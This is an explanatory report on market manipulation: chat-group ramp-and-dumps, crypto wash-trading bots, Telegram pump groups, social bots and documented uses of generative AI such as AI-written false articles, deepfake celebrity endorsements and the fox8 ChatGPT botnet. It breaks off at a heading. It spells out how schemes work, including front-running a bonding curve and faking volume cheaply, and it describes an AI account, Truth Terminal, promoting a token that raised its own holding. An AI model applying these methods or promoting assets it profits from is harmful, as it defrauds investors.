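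The China Liberal Education case led to indictments against seven people. The Justice Department alleges that people in China posed as U.S.-based investment advisers. In February 2026, the government opened a fund to compensate victims with money it had seized. In *U.S. Department of Justice Announces Compensation Process for Victims*, the head of the department's criminal division called the scheme "a coordinated act of both social and market manipulation" and said that many victims had lost their life savings.

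### The accounts behind CTRL Group

In June 2026, federal prosecutors in New York filed two civil complaints to keep more than $19.5 million in cash and stock that the government had seized. The Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* (2026) links the money to pump-and-dumps in CTRL Group and Dreamland, another Hong Kong company listed on Nasdaq. About $10.3 million came from the ten CTRL Group accounts and the rest from the Dreamland case. Promoters allegedly pitched Dreamland's stock as a "short squeeze", in which short sellers would have to buy at rising prices, as some did in GameStop.

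A civil forfeiture case is a claim against money or property, so the defendants in the CTRL Group complaint are ten sums of money. Prosecutors have to link the money to a crime but don't have to convict anyone. This is useful when the people behind the accounts live abroad, but it doesn't establish who organised the scheme.

According to the Justice Department, about 63,000 CTRL Group shares changed hands on June 2, 2025, and 44.2 million on June 3, nearly eleven times the number sold in the company's initial public offering. CTRL Group published no news that could explain the increase. It had reported net income of about $104,000 for its most recent half-year, and at the peak price of $54.91 its shares were worth about $840 million in total. Some of the promotional posts claimed that a chat group had recommended the stock earlier that day and that it was already up 353%.

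The trading records suggest preparation. Nine of the ten accounts opened between October 2024 and February 2025, two of them on the same day. Seven listed home addresses in Guangdong, China. Two accounts traded no other stock in 2025, and six more traded no other microcap. No single detail proves coordination, since a small investor may well hold only one stock, but together they are hard to explain as coincidence, especially given the shared computers.

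The accounts didn't all trade the same way. One account bought about 123,000 shares and sold nearly all of them before the promotion started, making about $99,000. It sold its last 7,066 shares in June at around $48 each and made more than three times as much. Another account bought 63,300 shares for about $492,000 on June 3, after the surge had begun, and sold them two days later for a profit of nearly $630,000. Without other evidence, that trade would look like a day trader's lucky guess.

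By June 10, five days after the last sales, three accounts had sent about $3.8 million to banks in Hong Kong, and the government seized only about $64,000 from those three. It seized much larger sums from other accounts, including $3.9 million from one, although at least some of those accounts had also sent money abroad. Investigators might have recovered more if they had moved faster, but they have to show that a price jump was suspicious and then trace the accounts that profited from it, while a wire transfer can take a day.

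CTRL Group's shares had fallen to $0.50 by March 2026, an eighth of their offering price.

### The cross-border charges of December 2026

On December 8, 2026, the SEC sued 17 people in a federal court in California over alleged schemes involving ten small companies on US exchanges, most of them based in Asia. *SEC Charges Seventeen Individuals* (Amyot, 2026) summarises the SEC's account, in which the schemes ran from at least October 2023 to early 2026. The defendants live in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States.

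The alleged method is the usual ramp-and-dump, run through WhatsApp "investment clubs" where supposed professionals first recommended famous stocks and then one of the ten small companies. The investors bought at the same time because they were following the same instructions, but their purchases looked like ordinary demand to anyone watching the market.

According to the SEC, the schemes generated millions of dollars in illicit profits and caused hundreds of millions in investor losses. Some of the money investors lost probably went to shareholders and traders outside the fraud. The SEC may also not have traced all the profits, since the 17 defendants allegedly worked with other people.

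The SEC accused the 17 of breaking the parts of its main anti-fraud rule that cover taking part in a fraudulent scheme, but not the part that covers false statements. The 17 allegedly built up and sold the shares. The SEC describes those who gave the advice in the chats as "unknown individuals", and they may not all have been human. The Atlas Trading defendants faced accusations under the whole rule because their own posts were the alleged deception.

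The case appears to be part of a larger group. On the same day, the SEC announced a series of actions charging 26 individuals and eight foreign and US-based entities, according to Newsfile's *SEC Charges 26 Individuals and 8 Foreign and U.S.-based Entities* (2026). The SEC has not yet had to prove its allegations against the 17 in court.

### Who did the talking, and could software do it?

In the older cases, the people who promoted a stock often traded it too, but in the chat-group cases, promoters and traders have mostly been different people.

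| Case | Who addressed the buyers | Who traded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lebed | Lebed, under several invented names | Lebed |
| Paid articles | Hired writers, some under invented names | Often not the writers, who earned fees |
| Atlas Trading (alleged) | Traders with large followings | The same traders |
| Gallagher | Gallagher, under a Twitter handle | Gallagher |
| Su indictment (alleged) | Invented advisers at sham firms | Foreign brokerage accounts |
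| CTRL Group (alleged) | Social-media accounts posting identical text | Ten accounts under ten names |
| December 2026 (alleged) | Unidentified people posing as professionals | The 17 defendants and others |

The hired writers would be the easiest part of these schemes to replace with software. An LLM can produce 250 favourable articles about small companies in a few hours, and a persona with 20 years of fund management experience requires only an invented biography. Someone would still have to find paying clients and get the articles onto a site that people read. Copying the same message onto hundreds of accounts, as in the CTRL Group case, didn't need an LLM, though one could have made the copies less obvious.

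An LLM would probably save the most work by playing the fake advisers. A ramp-and-dump can require weeks of conversation with many victims, in their own languages and at any hour. The advisers don't need real expertise, because the organisers supply the recommendations, and the victims never expect to meet them. A program that answered questions politely and passed on the day's instructions could do much of the job.

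The Atlas Trading defendants would be harder to replace with a program. Their alleged scheme relied on large audiences that took time to build, a podcast and a reputation for successful trading. A program could run an anonymous account and invent a trading record for it, since the followers of @Ultra_Calls mostly relied on what the account posted. But it would first have to compete with real traders for followers. Buying or hacking an established account might be quicker.

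Schemes that use AI still need money and brokerage accounts. The ten CTRL Group accounts spent about $5.6 million on shares, most of it months before the price jumped. Brokers check their customers' identities, so a scheme needs real people or convincing forgeries behind its accounts, as well as banks that will receive the proceeds. Investigators found much of their evidence in brokerage and bank records, and better-written posts would not have changed the login data, purchase dates or wire transfers.

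The same emphasis on trading records limits what the cases can show about AI. When the government identifies the sellers but not the advisers, its filings can't establish whether a person or a program wrote the chat messages.

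## How are bots used to manipulate crypto prices?

In the crypto cases, software carried out part of the manipulation, as several of the people who ran it explained to undercover agents. The word "bot" covers two kinds of tool. Trading bots place buy and sell orders, often to make a token look actively traded. Social bots post on social media, often to make a token look popular. A token can have millions of dollars in fake trading and no fake posts, or the reverse.

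### Bots that fake trading

In 2024, the FBI set up a fake cryptocurrency company called NexFundAI. It had a website and a token that traded on Uniswap, an exchange that runs as software on the Ethereum blockchain. People posing as its promoters met firms that called themselves market makers. A legitimate market maker keeps offers to buy and sell open so that other people can trade at any time, but these firms offered wash trading. One defendant, who called himself the "mastermind", said his bots bought and sold at the same moment and asked for $2,000 up front, according to Fortune (2024).

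That October, prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 individuals and companies. The Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud* lists three market makers accused over NexFundAI: ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade. A fourth, Gotbit, faced charges over similar work for other clients. The government seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that had made millions of dollars of wash trades in about 60 tokens.

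The bots didn't need AI or market forecasts. According to the Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*, a CLS Global employee described an algorithm that "basically does self-trades" from several wallets (blockchain accounts) so that the activity would look organic. ZM Quant employees allegedly told clients that their bots would trade ten or twenty times a minute. MyTrade's clients could set a daily volume for each exchange on a dashboard. Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, allegedly kept spreadsheets that compared "Created Volume" with "Market Volume", or natural trading.

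Bots can fake trading volume cheaply. *The Doge of Wall Street* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2021), a study of pump groups, puts typical exchange fees at 0.1% to 0.2%, which both the buyer and the seller pay. A bot that took both sides of $1 million in trades would therefore pay $2,000 to $4,000 in fees.

Clients buy fake volume to attract real buyers. Andriunin said in a 2019 interview that he had developed wash-trading code to get tokens onto larger exchanges and CoinMarketCap, a website that publishes information about "trending" cryptocurrencies. Liu Zhou, MyTrade's founder, told the supposed NexFundAI promoters that enough volume could persuade an exchange to waive its listing fee. He also said the objective was to find other buyers and make them "lose money in order to make profit".

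Leaders of Saitama, a token company whose market value peaked at $7.5 billion, allegedly began manipulating the token by hand in July 2021, arranging many small purchases from different wallets. One of them, Russell Armand, wrote on Telegram that the goal was to "create an illusion of massive buys and new holders". They later paid market makers, including ZM Quant and Gotbit, to wash trade the token, a service that the SEC's *Russell Armand, Maxwell Hernandez, Manpreet Singh Kohli, and Nam Tran* calls "market-manipulation-as-a-service". Armand and a colleague pleaded guilty, but the charges against Saitama's chief executive were still unproven when prosecutors announced them.

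The first firms to face charges have mostly admitted them. Zhou pleaded guilty in October 2024. CLS Global, a firm registered in the United Arab Emirates with more than 50 employees, pleaded guilty in January 2025. A judge ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from US crypto markets for three years. The SEC's *CLS Global FZC LLC* (2025) also reports a $425,000 civil penalty, which the criminal payment could offset.

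Gotbit and Andriunin pleaded guilty in March 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*, the firm had received tens of millions of dollars from clients. It forfeited about $23 million and had to stop operating. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison for Andriunin, but the judge sentenced him to eight. He served no more time because police in Portugal had arrested him eight months earlier, according to Reuters' *Russian cryptocurrency firm founder avoids further US prison time for fraud* (2025). By then, three market makers had resolved their criminal charges, but ZM Quant had not.

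NexFundAI shows that these firms were willing and able to fake trading. But because the client was the FBI, the operation can't show how much fake volume adds to a real token's price. Gotbit's plea is more useful on that point because the firm admitted to trades that artificially raised the price and volume of real tokens, including Saitama.

The IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026) describes indictments of ten employees and executives of Gotbit, Vortex, Antier and Contrarian, after an operation in which the FBI created several tokens. Prosecutors allege that the defendants faked trading volume and planned to sell tokens at the inflated price. Two Gotbit employees have pleaded guilty and been sentenced, and Singapore has extradited three other defendants.

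The SEC has dropped civil claims against five defendants in its crypto wash trading cases, according to Corso's *SEC Walks Away From Five Crypto Wash Trading Cases* (2026). In July 2026, it filed a proposed settlement with Gotbit after dropping its claims against one of the firm's directors, according to the SEC's *Gotbit Consulting LLC a/k/a Gotbit Hedge Fund and Fedor Kedrov* (2026).

### An announced pump, second by second

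Members of pump groups, by contrast, know they are taking part in a manipulation and hope to sell to outsiders, or to slower members, before the price falls. The leaders announce the exchange and the exact time hours or days ahead, but name the token only at that time.

*The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Xu and Livshits, 2018) traces one pump trade by trade. On November 14, 2018, at least four Telegram channels, the largest with 12,333 members, took part in a pump of BVB, a nearly inactive token on the Cryptopia exchange.

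| Time since the first announcement | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1 second | Someone, probably using a bot, completes the first purchase |
| 18 seconds | The price peaks at about three times its starting level |
| 19 seconds | The slowest channel names the token |
| 3.5 minutes | The price is below where it started |

Anyone who relied on the slowest channel had no chance of a profit. The pump was tiny, with only 322 trades worth 1.41 bitcoin (about $8,000) in the first 15 minutes, although the announcement had 1,376 views. Purchases came to 1.06 bitcoin and sales to only 0.58, so many buyers were probably left holding a token that almost nobody wanted.

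La Morgia and colleagues examined a much larger pump by Big Pump Signal, a group that had more than 200,000 Telegram members at its peak. Its higher-ranked members spent about 65 bitcoin on a token called OAX in the first second of their buying, and ordinary members followed two seconds later with about 26 bitcoin. But during the first wave, before outsiders had time to react, someone had already sold nearly 10 bitcoin's worth, including a single sale of more than 4 bitcoin at 41% above the starting price. La Morgia and colleagues suspect that the organisers had placed this sell order in advance, though they couldn't rule out a lucky outsider.

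The main benefit of higher rank in a pump group is learning the token's name seconds before other members. Big Pump Signal gave members who recruited five people the name one second early, and those who recruited 250 got it ten seconds early. Other groups sold VIP status for between 0.01 and 0.1 bitcoin. In a pump that peaks after 18 seconds, a ten-second lead matters more than trading skill. Rewarding recruitment also encourages members to bring in newcomers, who are the most likely to buy too late.

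Some members used bots to read the announcement and buy before anyone else. Big Pump Signal's leaders responded by posting the token's name as a distorted image that software would struggle to read. The bots took profits that the organisers wanted for themselves or their recruiters, but they didn't fake anything.

The organisers must also keep the token's name secret. In January 2021, a Telegram group with 200,000 members told them to buy the token XRP at a set time on February 1. Many bought early, the price jumped 56% days beforehand, and the group couldn't push it any higher at the set time.

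### How common pumps are and who profits

Xu and Livshits counted 412 pumps between June 2018 and February 2019, about two a day. La Morgia and colleagues found 902 between July 2017 and January 2021, counting pumps organised by several groups only once. The true total is higher, because their count covers only 20 groups and some groups delete their messages. Of the 340 targeted tokens with price data, 182 had traded less than $10,000 in the day before the pump. The typical price rise varies a lot between exchanges. *PumpSense* (2026) cites earlier studies that found spikes of more than 60% within minutes and, in extreme cases, more than 1,800%.

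Xu and Livshits estimated that the organisers of 348 pumps made about 200 bitcoin in total, or $1.1 million at prices of the time. That is an average of about $3,300 per pump, but it depended heavily on the exchange:

| Exchange | Pumps | Estimated return | Average profit per pump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binance | 51 | 15% | $16,700 |
| Cryptopia | 180 | 57% | $1,400 |
| Bittrex | 15 | 7% | $350 |
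| Yobit | 102 | 52% | $310 |

The smallest exchanges gave the highest percentage returns because their tokens traded thinly, but total profits there were small. Most of the profit came from Binance, where returns were lower.

These estimates are rough because the exchanges didn't reveal who made each trade. Xu and Livshits instead assumed that the organisers bought just before the announcement and were the only sellers until the price peaked. Members with bots and head starts must have made some of those sales, which makes the estimates too high. But organisers who bought days earlier probably paid less than Xu and Livshits assumed.

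*Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump* (Li, Shin and Wang, 2025) found that prices rose before pumps started, which suggests that insiders were buying and later selling to outsiders. Wallet records were consistent with people joining repeatedly out of a taste for gambling, overconfidence, and a habit of repeating whatever paid off last time. Evidence from two occasions when exchanges changed their policies on pumps suggested that pumps make tokens harder to trade and lower their prices, which would hurt holders who never took part. *PumpSense* cites research that puts the long-run fall at roughly 30% a year after a pump.

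*Perseus* (2025), a study on tracing pump organisers, finds that synchronised pumps like BVB's are now less common than "crowd-pumps", in which the messages give prices at which to buy and sell, because crowd-pumps don't require everyone to act at the same second. La Morgia and colleagues use the term differently, for a surge that no one directs. Their example is Dogecoin, which rose more than 800% in 24 hours in January 2021 after a one-line Reddit post by a user who rarely wrote about finance. Several earlier Reddit posts proposing a Dogecoin pump had not affected the price.

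### Predicting and flagging a pump

Pump organisers usually buy a token before they name it, and that buying can reveal which one they chose. Xu and Livshits trained a model to predict the target from features such as a token's size, its earlier pumps and its recent price and volume. In tests, it scored a pumped token above an unpumped one more than 90% of the time. But the exchange Cryptopia had 852 trading pairs, so dozens of other tokens could still rank above the real target. Even so, a strategy based on the model would have returned as much as 60% on small investments over eleven weeks, because the wrong tokens lost little on average.

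*Real-Time Machine Learning Detection of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (Bolz, Patsias and colleagues, 2024) tested a model for identifying the tokens targeted by pumps on the Poloniex exchange. The model ranked 50 tokens for each of 43 pumps, and the real target was in its top five for 24 of them. Random guessing would place the target in the top five for about four.

Detecting a pump is easier once it has begun. Members in a hurry use market orders, which buy immediately at whatever price sellers are asking, while ordinary traders use them sparingly. La Morgia and colleagues built a detector that looks for sudden bursts of these orders and tested it on 317 pumps on Binance. It detected 91% of them within 25 seconds, and 98% of its alerts were correct. An earlier detector based on hourly prices and volumes detected 79%, and barely half of its alerts were correct.

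Those figures come from the three days around each known pump. When La Morgia and colleagues ran the detector on the rest of their data, it raised 86 more alerts that they couldn't match to any announcement. They believe nearly all of these were real pumps by groups they couldn't see. If all 86 were false alarms, about a quarter of all the detector's alerts would have been wrong. Even 25 seconds is too late to warn anyone about a pump like BVB's, which peaked after 18 seconds. Larger Binance pumps can last minutes or longer, so a warning might help more outsiders.

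### Bots that fake enthusiasm

A few seconds after a pump starts, its leaders ask members to spread the news, a practice that traders call shilling. The members post about the rising price on Twitter without mentioning the pump. Minutes later, the most active ones post fake news in the token's own Telegram and Reddit communities. La Morgia and colleagues collected fake stories that Goldman Sachs was offering a token called Platinumx and that Nvidia had invested $50 million in Gridcoin.

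Software then repeats the message automatically. Exchanges and price-tracking sites add the token to their lists of top gainers, and social bots with many followers post about the rise. Other programs buy on one exchange to sell on another, which spreads the price increase to exchanges the group never targeted. When a group pumped a token called DATA on Binance in September 2018, its price there rose from about $0.035 to $0.092, and it also reached $0.056 on Bitfinex. Many of these programs belong to people with no connection to the pump and only react to the price.

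Some bots recruit people into pump-and-dump schemes by posting invitations to Telegram channels. In *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation*, Nizzoli and colleagues (2020) collected more than 50 million messages by almost 7 million users of Twitter, Telegram and Discord over three months. Of the Twitter accounts that shared invitations to Telegram or Discord channels, more than 56% were bots or had been suspended by Twitter. Among the invitations posted by bots, 93% led to pump-and-dump channels on Telegram. About a fifth of the Telegram channels in the study took part in pump-and-dumps or Ponzi schemes, while there was very little of either on Discord.

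*Identifying and Analyzing Cryptocurrency Manipulations in Social Media* (Mirtaheri et al., 2021) found significantly more bot activity in crypto-related tweets during pump attempts. As with the FTSE 100 bots, some of this activity could be a reaction to the price. The unusual bursts of Telegram activity that *Don't You Know, Pump it Up!* matches to pump-like price moves could also be reactions to the price.

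Cashtag piggybacking is harder to explain as a reaction to news. On Twitter, a dollar sign before a ticker, as in $AAPL, links to other posts about that company. A bot can mention a nearly worthless stock beside several famous ones, and the post will appear to people who search for the famous ones. Cresci and colleagues (2019), in *Cashtag Piggybacking*, found coordinated groups of bots doing this among 9 million tweets about American stocks. A detection program classified 71% of the accounts that posted suspicious tweets as bots, and Twitter suspended 37% of them within a few months. These shares apply only to accounts that already looked suspicious. The study covers stocks, but the method works the same way for tokens, which also have cashtags.

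The bots in these three studies predate widely available LLMs. Newer bots can write original posts. Researchers found that fox8, a network of Twitter accounts, used ChatGPT to promote crypto websites. None of the studies shows how many people bought a token because of a bot's post.

### Memecoins and paid enthusiasm

Memecoins are tokens based on a joke or an internet trend, with no business behind them. Their price depends almost entirely on attention, so social media posts affect it more than they affect the share price of a company with earnings. Anyone can create a memecoin within minutes on launch sites such as pump.fun, which runs on the Solana blockchain. The token then goes on sale at a price that rises as people buy and falls as they sell, set by a formula called a bonding curve.

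This gives the first buyers a large advantage. Suppose the price starts near zero and rises by $0.0001 for every 100 million tokens sold. A group buys the first 100 million for $5,000. Followers buy the next 300 million for $75,000, which takes the price to $0.0004. The group then sells its tokens for $35,000, a profit of $30,000. If the followers also sell, they get back $45,000, a loss of $30,000.

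A token's early buyers may have no connection to its creators. Some people run bots that buy every new token that looks promising, within moments of its launch. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) studies such buyers on pump.fun, where the important question is whether wallets that buy at about the same time belong to one team.

Promoters can also pay real people to post. Kaito, a crypto company, scored users' posts about crypto projects on X and rewarded the users for them. In January 2026, X stopped allowing apps that pay people for posts, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed such apps for a lot of low-quality AI content and spam replies. Paid posts aren't independent opinions, so they can affect readers in much the same way as astroturfing, even though the posters are real people and some may believe what they write.

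A few accounts that promote tokens openly present themselves as AI. The best-known is Truth Terminal, an LLM-based account on X created by Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand. In October 2024 it began to praise GOAT, a memecoin that an anonymous user had launched on pump.fun. GOAT's market value passed $1 billion the following month. The attraction was the novelty, so nobody had to believe that Truth Terminal was human or that its posts were true. People sent GOAT to a wallet that Ayrey had set up for the account, so its posts could also raise the value of its own holding.

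This is the clearest case in which an AI account's posts came before a very large rise in a token's price. It isn't evidence of astroturfing, because it involved one account that didn't pretend to be a crowd. It also can't show how much of the rise came from the posts rather than from press coverage and traders who wanted to own the first famous AI memecoin.

### Why tokens suit manipulators

A company must meet Nasdaq's requirements and file accounts before its shares can trade there. A token's creator can skip these steps by using a decentralised exchange, where anyone can trade without a company's approval. *Detecting Crypto Pump-and-Dump Schemes* warns that fraud can spread on such exchanges with minimal oversight. Larger exchanges choose which tokens to list, but some of their checks rely on trading volume, which Gotbit and its competitors sold.

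Creators can also keep a large share of the tokens for themselves, or divide them among wallets that look unrelated. This leaves few tokens for the public to trade, as in the CTRL Group case, and costs much less to arrange than a stock listing.

Crypto markets never close, so pump organisers can choose an hour when most of their followers are awake. La Morgia and colleagues found that most pumps took place in the late afternoon in Europe. Buyers also get no overnight break in which to reconsider a price that has tripled.

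Exchanges have mixed incentives too. Pumps bring them a lot of trading fees, but the rush can also freeze their websites. In October 2018, the Russian exchange YoBit openly organised three pumps, announcing that it would choose a random token and buy one bitcoin's worth every minute or two, ten times in all. The first token, Putin Coin, had $36 in trades the previous day. Its price rose to about fourteen times its opening level, then fell back within hours. Exchanges that want to discourage pumps may have some success. Bittrex hosted 42 of the 54 pumps that La Morgia and colleagues studied from before it warned that it would ban participants, and 48 of the 817 from afterwards. But the groups mostly moved elsewhere.

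### What the public ledger gives away

Investigators in the CTRL Group case needed private brokerage and login records to connect ten accounts. On a public blockchain, anyone can see which wallets bought a token, when, how much they paid and where they sent the proceeds. If twenty wallets received their money from the same source, bought in the same second and sold together, a researcher can find the pattern without a court order. Gotbit employees told prospective clients how the firm used multiple accounts to avoid detection on the public blockchain.

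However, the blockchain doesn't record every trade or identify the traders. On large exchanges such as Binance, customers' trades appear only in the company's private records, and the blockchain shows just deposits and withdrawals, so Xu and Livshits had to guess which sales belonged to organisers. Even when trades are public, two wallets funded from the same source may belong to one person, or to two strangers who withdrew from the same exchange.

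The evidence in the NexFundAI case came from people as well as from the blockchain. CLS Global's traders used the firm's own wallets and sent reports to their client on the trading volume the firm's algorithm had created. The client was the FBI, so the agency knew which trades were fake and who had made them.

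## Has generative AI been used to manipulate a market?

Generative AI has been used to manipulate a market, at least on a small scale. In August 2026, a Chinese regulator punished a futures trader who had published 17 false articles, written with AI, about a soda-ash producer while trading soda-ash contracts. American prosecutors also describe a far larger scheme, in which deepfakes (realistic AI-generated videos of real people) drew investors into a pump-and-dump.

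In the clearest cases, someone uses AI to produce a falsehood about something that trades in a real market, and profits by trading. Many incidents lack at least one of these elements. For example, an AI image generator probably made the fake Pentagon picture that briefly moved the S&P 500 in 2023, but nobody has shown that its creator traded on it.

| Case | What AI made | Real market? | Trading profit? | Status |
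| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun Zheyuan, 2023 | 17 articles | Yes | 85,000 yuan | Regulator's decision |
| Ostin Technology, 2025 | Deepfake videos and advertisements | Yes | Over $110 million | Allegation |
| Ban Keke, 2025 | One rewritten article | Yes | Gain of 174 yuan, probably not from trading | Regulator's decision |
| Xiang and others, 2026 | A rumour posted from over 20 accounts | Yes | None reported | Police penalty |
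| Wang, 2026 | One long article | Yes | None reported | Police penalty |
| fox8, 2023 | Posts from over 1,000 accounts | No | None reported | Academic study |
| Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, 2024–2025 | Nothing alleged | No | None, because the platforms kept the deposits | Allegation |

### The soda-ash articles

Sun ran an account called "Dikan" on a publishing platform owned by Baidu, the Chinese search company. On November 28, 2023, he posted four similar articles saying that a boiler failure had stopped soda-ash production at a company in Inner Mongolia and that repairs would take at least six months. Two days later, he posted 13 more, saying that an earthquake had damaged the company's factory. Soda ash is a raw material for glass, and its price would normally rise if a large producer stopped production for a long time.

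The most detailed account of the decision is *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. By the day after publication, the first batch of articles had 2,061 reads and the second had 6,733, or about 520 per article. The number of readers was probably smaller, because one person may have opened several of the near-identical articles.

*用AI编造期货市场“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026), from China's official rumour-control platform (中国互联网联合辟谣平台), reports that the 13 earthquake articles went out within 42 minutes. That is about one every three and a half minutes, which would be hard to do without software. The last appeared 12 minutes before the evening session for soda-ash futures opened at 9 p.m. That timing may have been deliberate, though someone who wrote in his spare time might also post in the evening.

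Sun made 85,028.85 yuan (about $12,000) after fees from trading soda-ash futures during this period. The Sichuan branch of China's securities regulator confiscated the profit and fined him another 400,000 yuan. It rejected all five of his defences:

- He said the offence was minor and had no real effect on the market. The regulator answered that he had disrupted the normal flow of information in the futures market.
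- He denied being at fault. The regulator found clear intent, because he had made up the articles and published them without checking anything.
- He said his profits didn't come from the false information. The regulator counted everything he had earned on the futures during the period as unlawful gain.
- He said he had a long-standing mental illness, had cooperated and deserved a lighter penalty. The regulator replied that he had not shown that he was unable to control his actions, and that it had already taken his cooperation into account.
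- He said the investigation had exceeded its time limit. The regulator disagreed.

The regulator didn't need to measure how far the articles had moved the price, because none of these answers depended on it. Soda ash is one of China's more heavily traded commodity futures, so a few thousand reads probably had little effect on its price. Sun's profit can't be used to measure that effect, because he may have made much of the money from price moves that would have happened anyway. The decision establishes that he used AI to write falsehoods about soda ash and made money trading it, but not that the falsehoods caused his profit.

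Some readers took the articles seriously. Investors asked the company on a stock exchange website whether the reports were true, someone complained to the regulator's hotline, and the company's lawyers told Sun to stop. 每日经济新闻's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business newspaper, credits big-data surveillance with catching such a small profit among so many trades. The complaints may have been just as important, since they identified his account.

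Sun had a much faster way to write messages, but Jonathan Lebed made about twice as much per stock by typing his own. Lebed's stocks were thinly traded, so their prices were much easier to move.

### Ostin Technology

The alleged profits in the Ostin Technology case are thousands of times larger than Sun's. Ostin, a Chinese maker of display screens, is listed on Nasdaq. In September 2025, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against its co-chief executive, Lai Kui Sen, and a financial adviser, Yan Zhao. According to the US Department of Justice's *Co-CEO of Chinese Publicly Traded Technology Company and Financial Advisor Indicted*, they arranged for fifteen co-conspirators to receive tens of millions of shares through two sham transactions, with the conspirators paying nothing for more than 70 million of them.

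The promotion allegedly began on April 15, 2025, the day the first cheap shares arrived. Promoters impersonated real investment advisers and used social media to give a false impression of widespread buying. The conspirators sold their shares for a profit of more than $110 million. On June 26, the stock lost over 94% of its value, wiping out more than $950 million of market capitalisation.

Caixin's *A U.S.-Listed Chinese Microcap Sat at the Center of a $110 Million* (2026) reports US prosecutors' account of how AI was used in the scheme. Fabricated videos and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram impersonated Elon Musk, the investors Bill Ackman and Kevin O'Leary, and the market commentator Tom Lee. People who clicked were sent to WhatsApp groups posing as private investment clubs, where "advisers" promised returns of 20% to 30% per trade. Seven shareholders from six countries have also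 sued Ostin and nine of its officers and directors over the deepfakes, according to InvestmentNews' *Shareholders accuse Ostin Technology of deepfake-driven $950M pump-and-dump scheme* (2026).

If the allegations are true, this is by far the most profitable known use of generative AI in a pump-and-dump. But the AI supplied deepfaked celebrity endorsements at the start of an otherwise ordinary ramp-and-dump, and it isn't publicly known whether people or software then ran the chats. The deepfakes may have drawn in more victims than plain advertisements would have, but this kind of scheme doesn't require them, since prosecutors describe none in the China Liberal Education case.

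### Rumours written for clicks

In other Chinese cases, people used AI to write falsehoods about the stock market, apparently to attract readers rather than to make trading profits. In August 2025, Feng Pengpeng published an article on the messaging app WeChat falsely claiming that a customer had greatly increased its chip orders from a listed company. Ban Keke, another online writer, published a rewritten version that exaggerated the claims further.

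In May 2026, Beijing's securities regulator fined Feng 200,000 yuan and Ban 250,000 yuan, and confiscated their gains of 119.83 yuan and 173.70 yuan. Gains that small look more like advertising income than trading profit. Feng's fine was the legal minimum. Chinese securities law sets a fine of 200,000 to 2 million yuan for anyone who disrupts the market with false information and gains less than 200,000 yuan, according to *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

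Ban asked for a lighter penalty, arguing that an AI tool had written the text and that the failure to check it involved no malice. The regulator replied that a writer with a following should have known the effect such an article could have. The evidence that AI wrote the article comes from Ban, who hoped the claim would reduce the penalty. The regulator didn't need to decide whether the claim was true, because it would also have punished an article written by a person.

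Police in Sichuan punished a woman surnamed Wang over an article about the stock market that she posted on May 20, 2026. She had used an LLM to write the article, which was about 3,000 Chinese characters long. 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, says that it included made-up claims about a stamp duty and about letting investors sell shares on the day they buy them. Police concluded that she wanted to earn money from online traffic.

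In November 2026, China's securities regulator and police published four more cases, two of which involved AI (reproduced in 中金在线's *两部门联合公布4起编造传播资本市场虚假信息典型案例*, 2026). In March, a person surnamed Xiang and others used AI software to produce a false report that the regulator was suspending initial public offerings, and posted it from more than 20 accounts. That comes closer to astroturfing than Sun's articles, which all appeared under one name, but the statement doesn't mention any trading by the group.

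The second case involved an unchecked claim that may have been an AI system's mistake. In February, after someone else had invented a rumour about a 25% tax on internet companies, a person surnamed Lu posted an app's AI-generated claim that a sales tax on online games would rise from 6% to 32%. A third person reposted it to a larger audience. The authorities say that such tax rumours noticeably disturbed the industry's shares, but they don't separate the effect of the AI-generated claim from that of the invented one, so it is unclear how much the AI text added.

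GMT8 Press' *Strictly crack down on malicious violations such as manipulating the stock market* (2026) reports that China's securities regulator handled 19 cases involving false information in 2025, but does not give the number that used AI.

### Personas that ChatGPT wrote

The best-documented network of AI personas promoted suspicious crypto and news websites, not a stock or token. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described the network, called fox8, in the Observatory on Social Media's 2023 paper *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. Its 1,140 Twitter accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, illustrated them with stolen images, and replied to and retweeted each other.

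The fox8 accounts revealed themselves by accident. When ChatGPT refused a request, its answer often contained the phrase "as an AI language model", and the software posted the refusal as an ordinary tweet. Yang and Menczer searched for such phrases and then traced the connected accounts. The best available programs for detecting LLM-written text couldn't distinguish fox8's posts from those of real people, although the accounts' coordinated behaviour did stand out.

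This search would have missed any network whose operator deleted the refusals, so fox8 may be one of the more careless networks in a larger group. Fox8 shows that by 2023 someone could run a thousand AI personas that talked to each other about crypto. The study doesn't show that any token's price changed or that the operator traded.

AI companies have found fraudsters using their models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for a romance-baiting scam, apparently run from Cambodia. In such a scam, a stranger courts the victim online and then suggests a fake investment. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a Telegram bot used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, to help romance scammers write emotionally convincing messages. Its operator advertised more than 10,000 monthly users.

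These reports are good evidence that criminals use LLMs to win people's trust, since the companies can see what their customers ask for. But the operations they describe take money directly from victims rather than through market manipulation. A company also can't see what people do with other firms' models, or with open-weight models on their own computers.

### What the FBI's figures count

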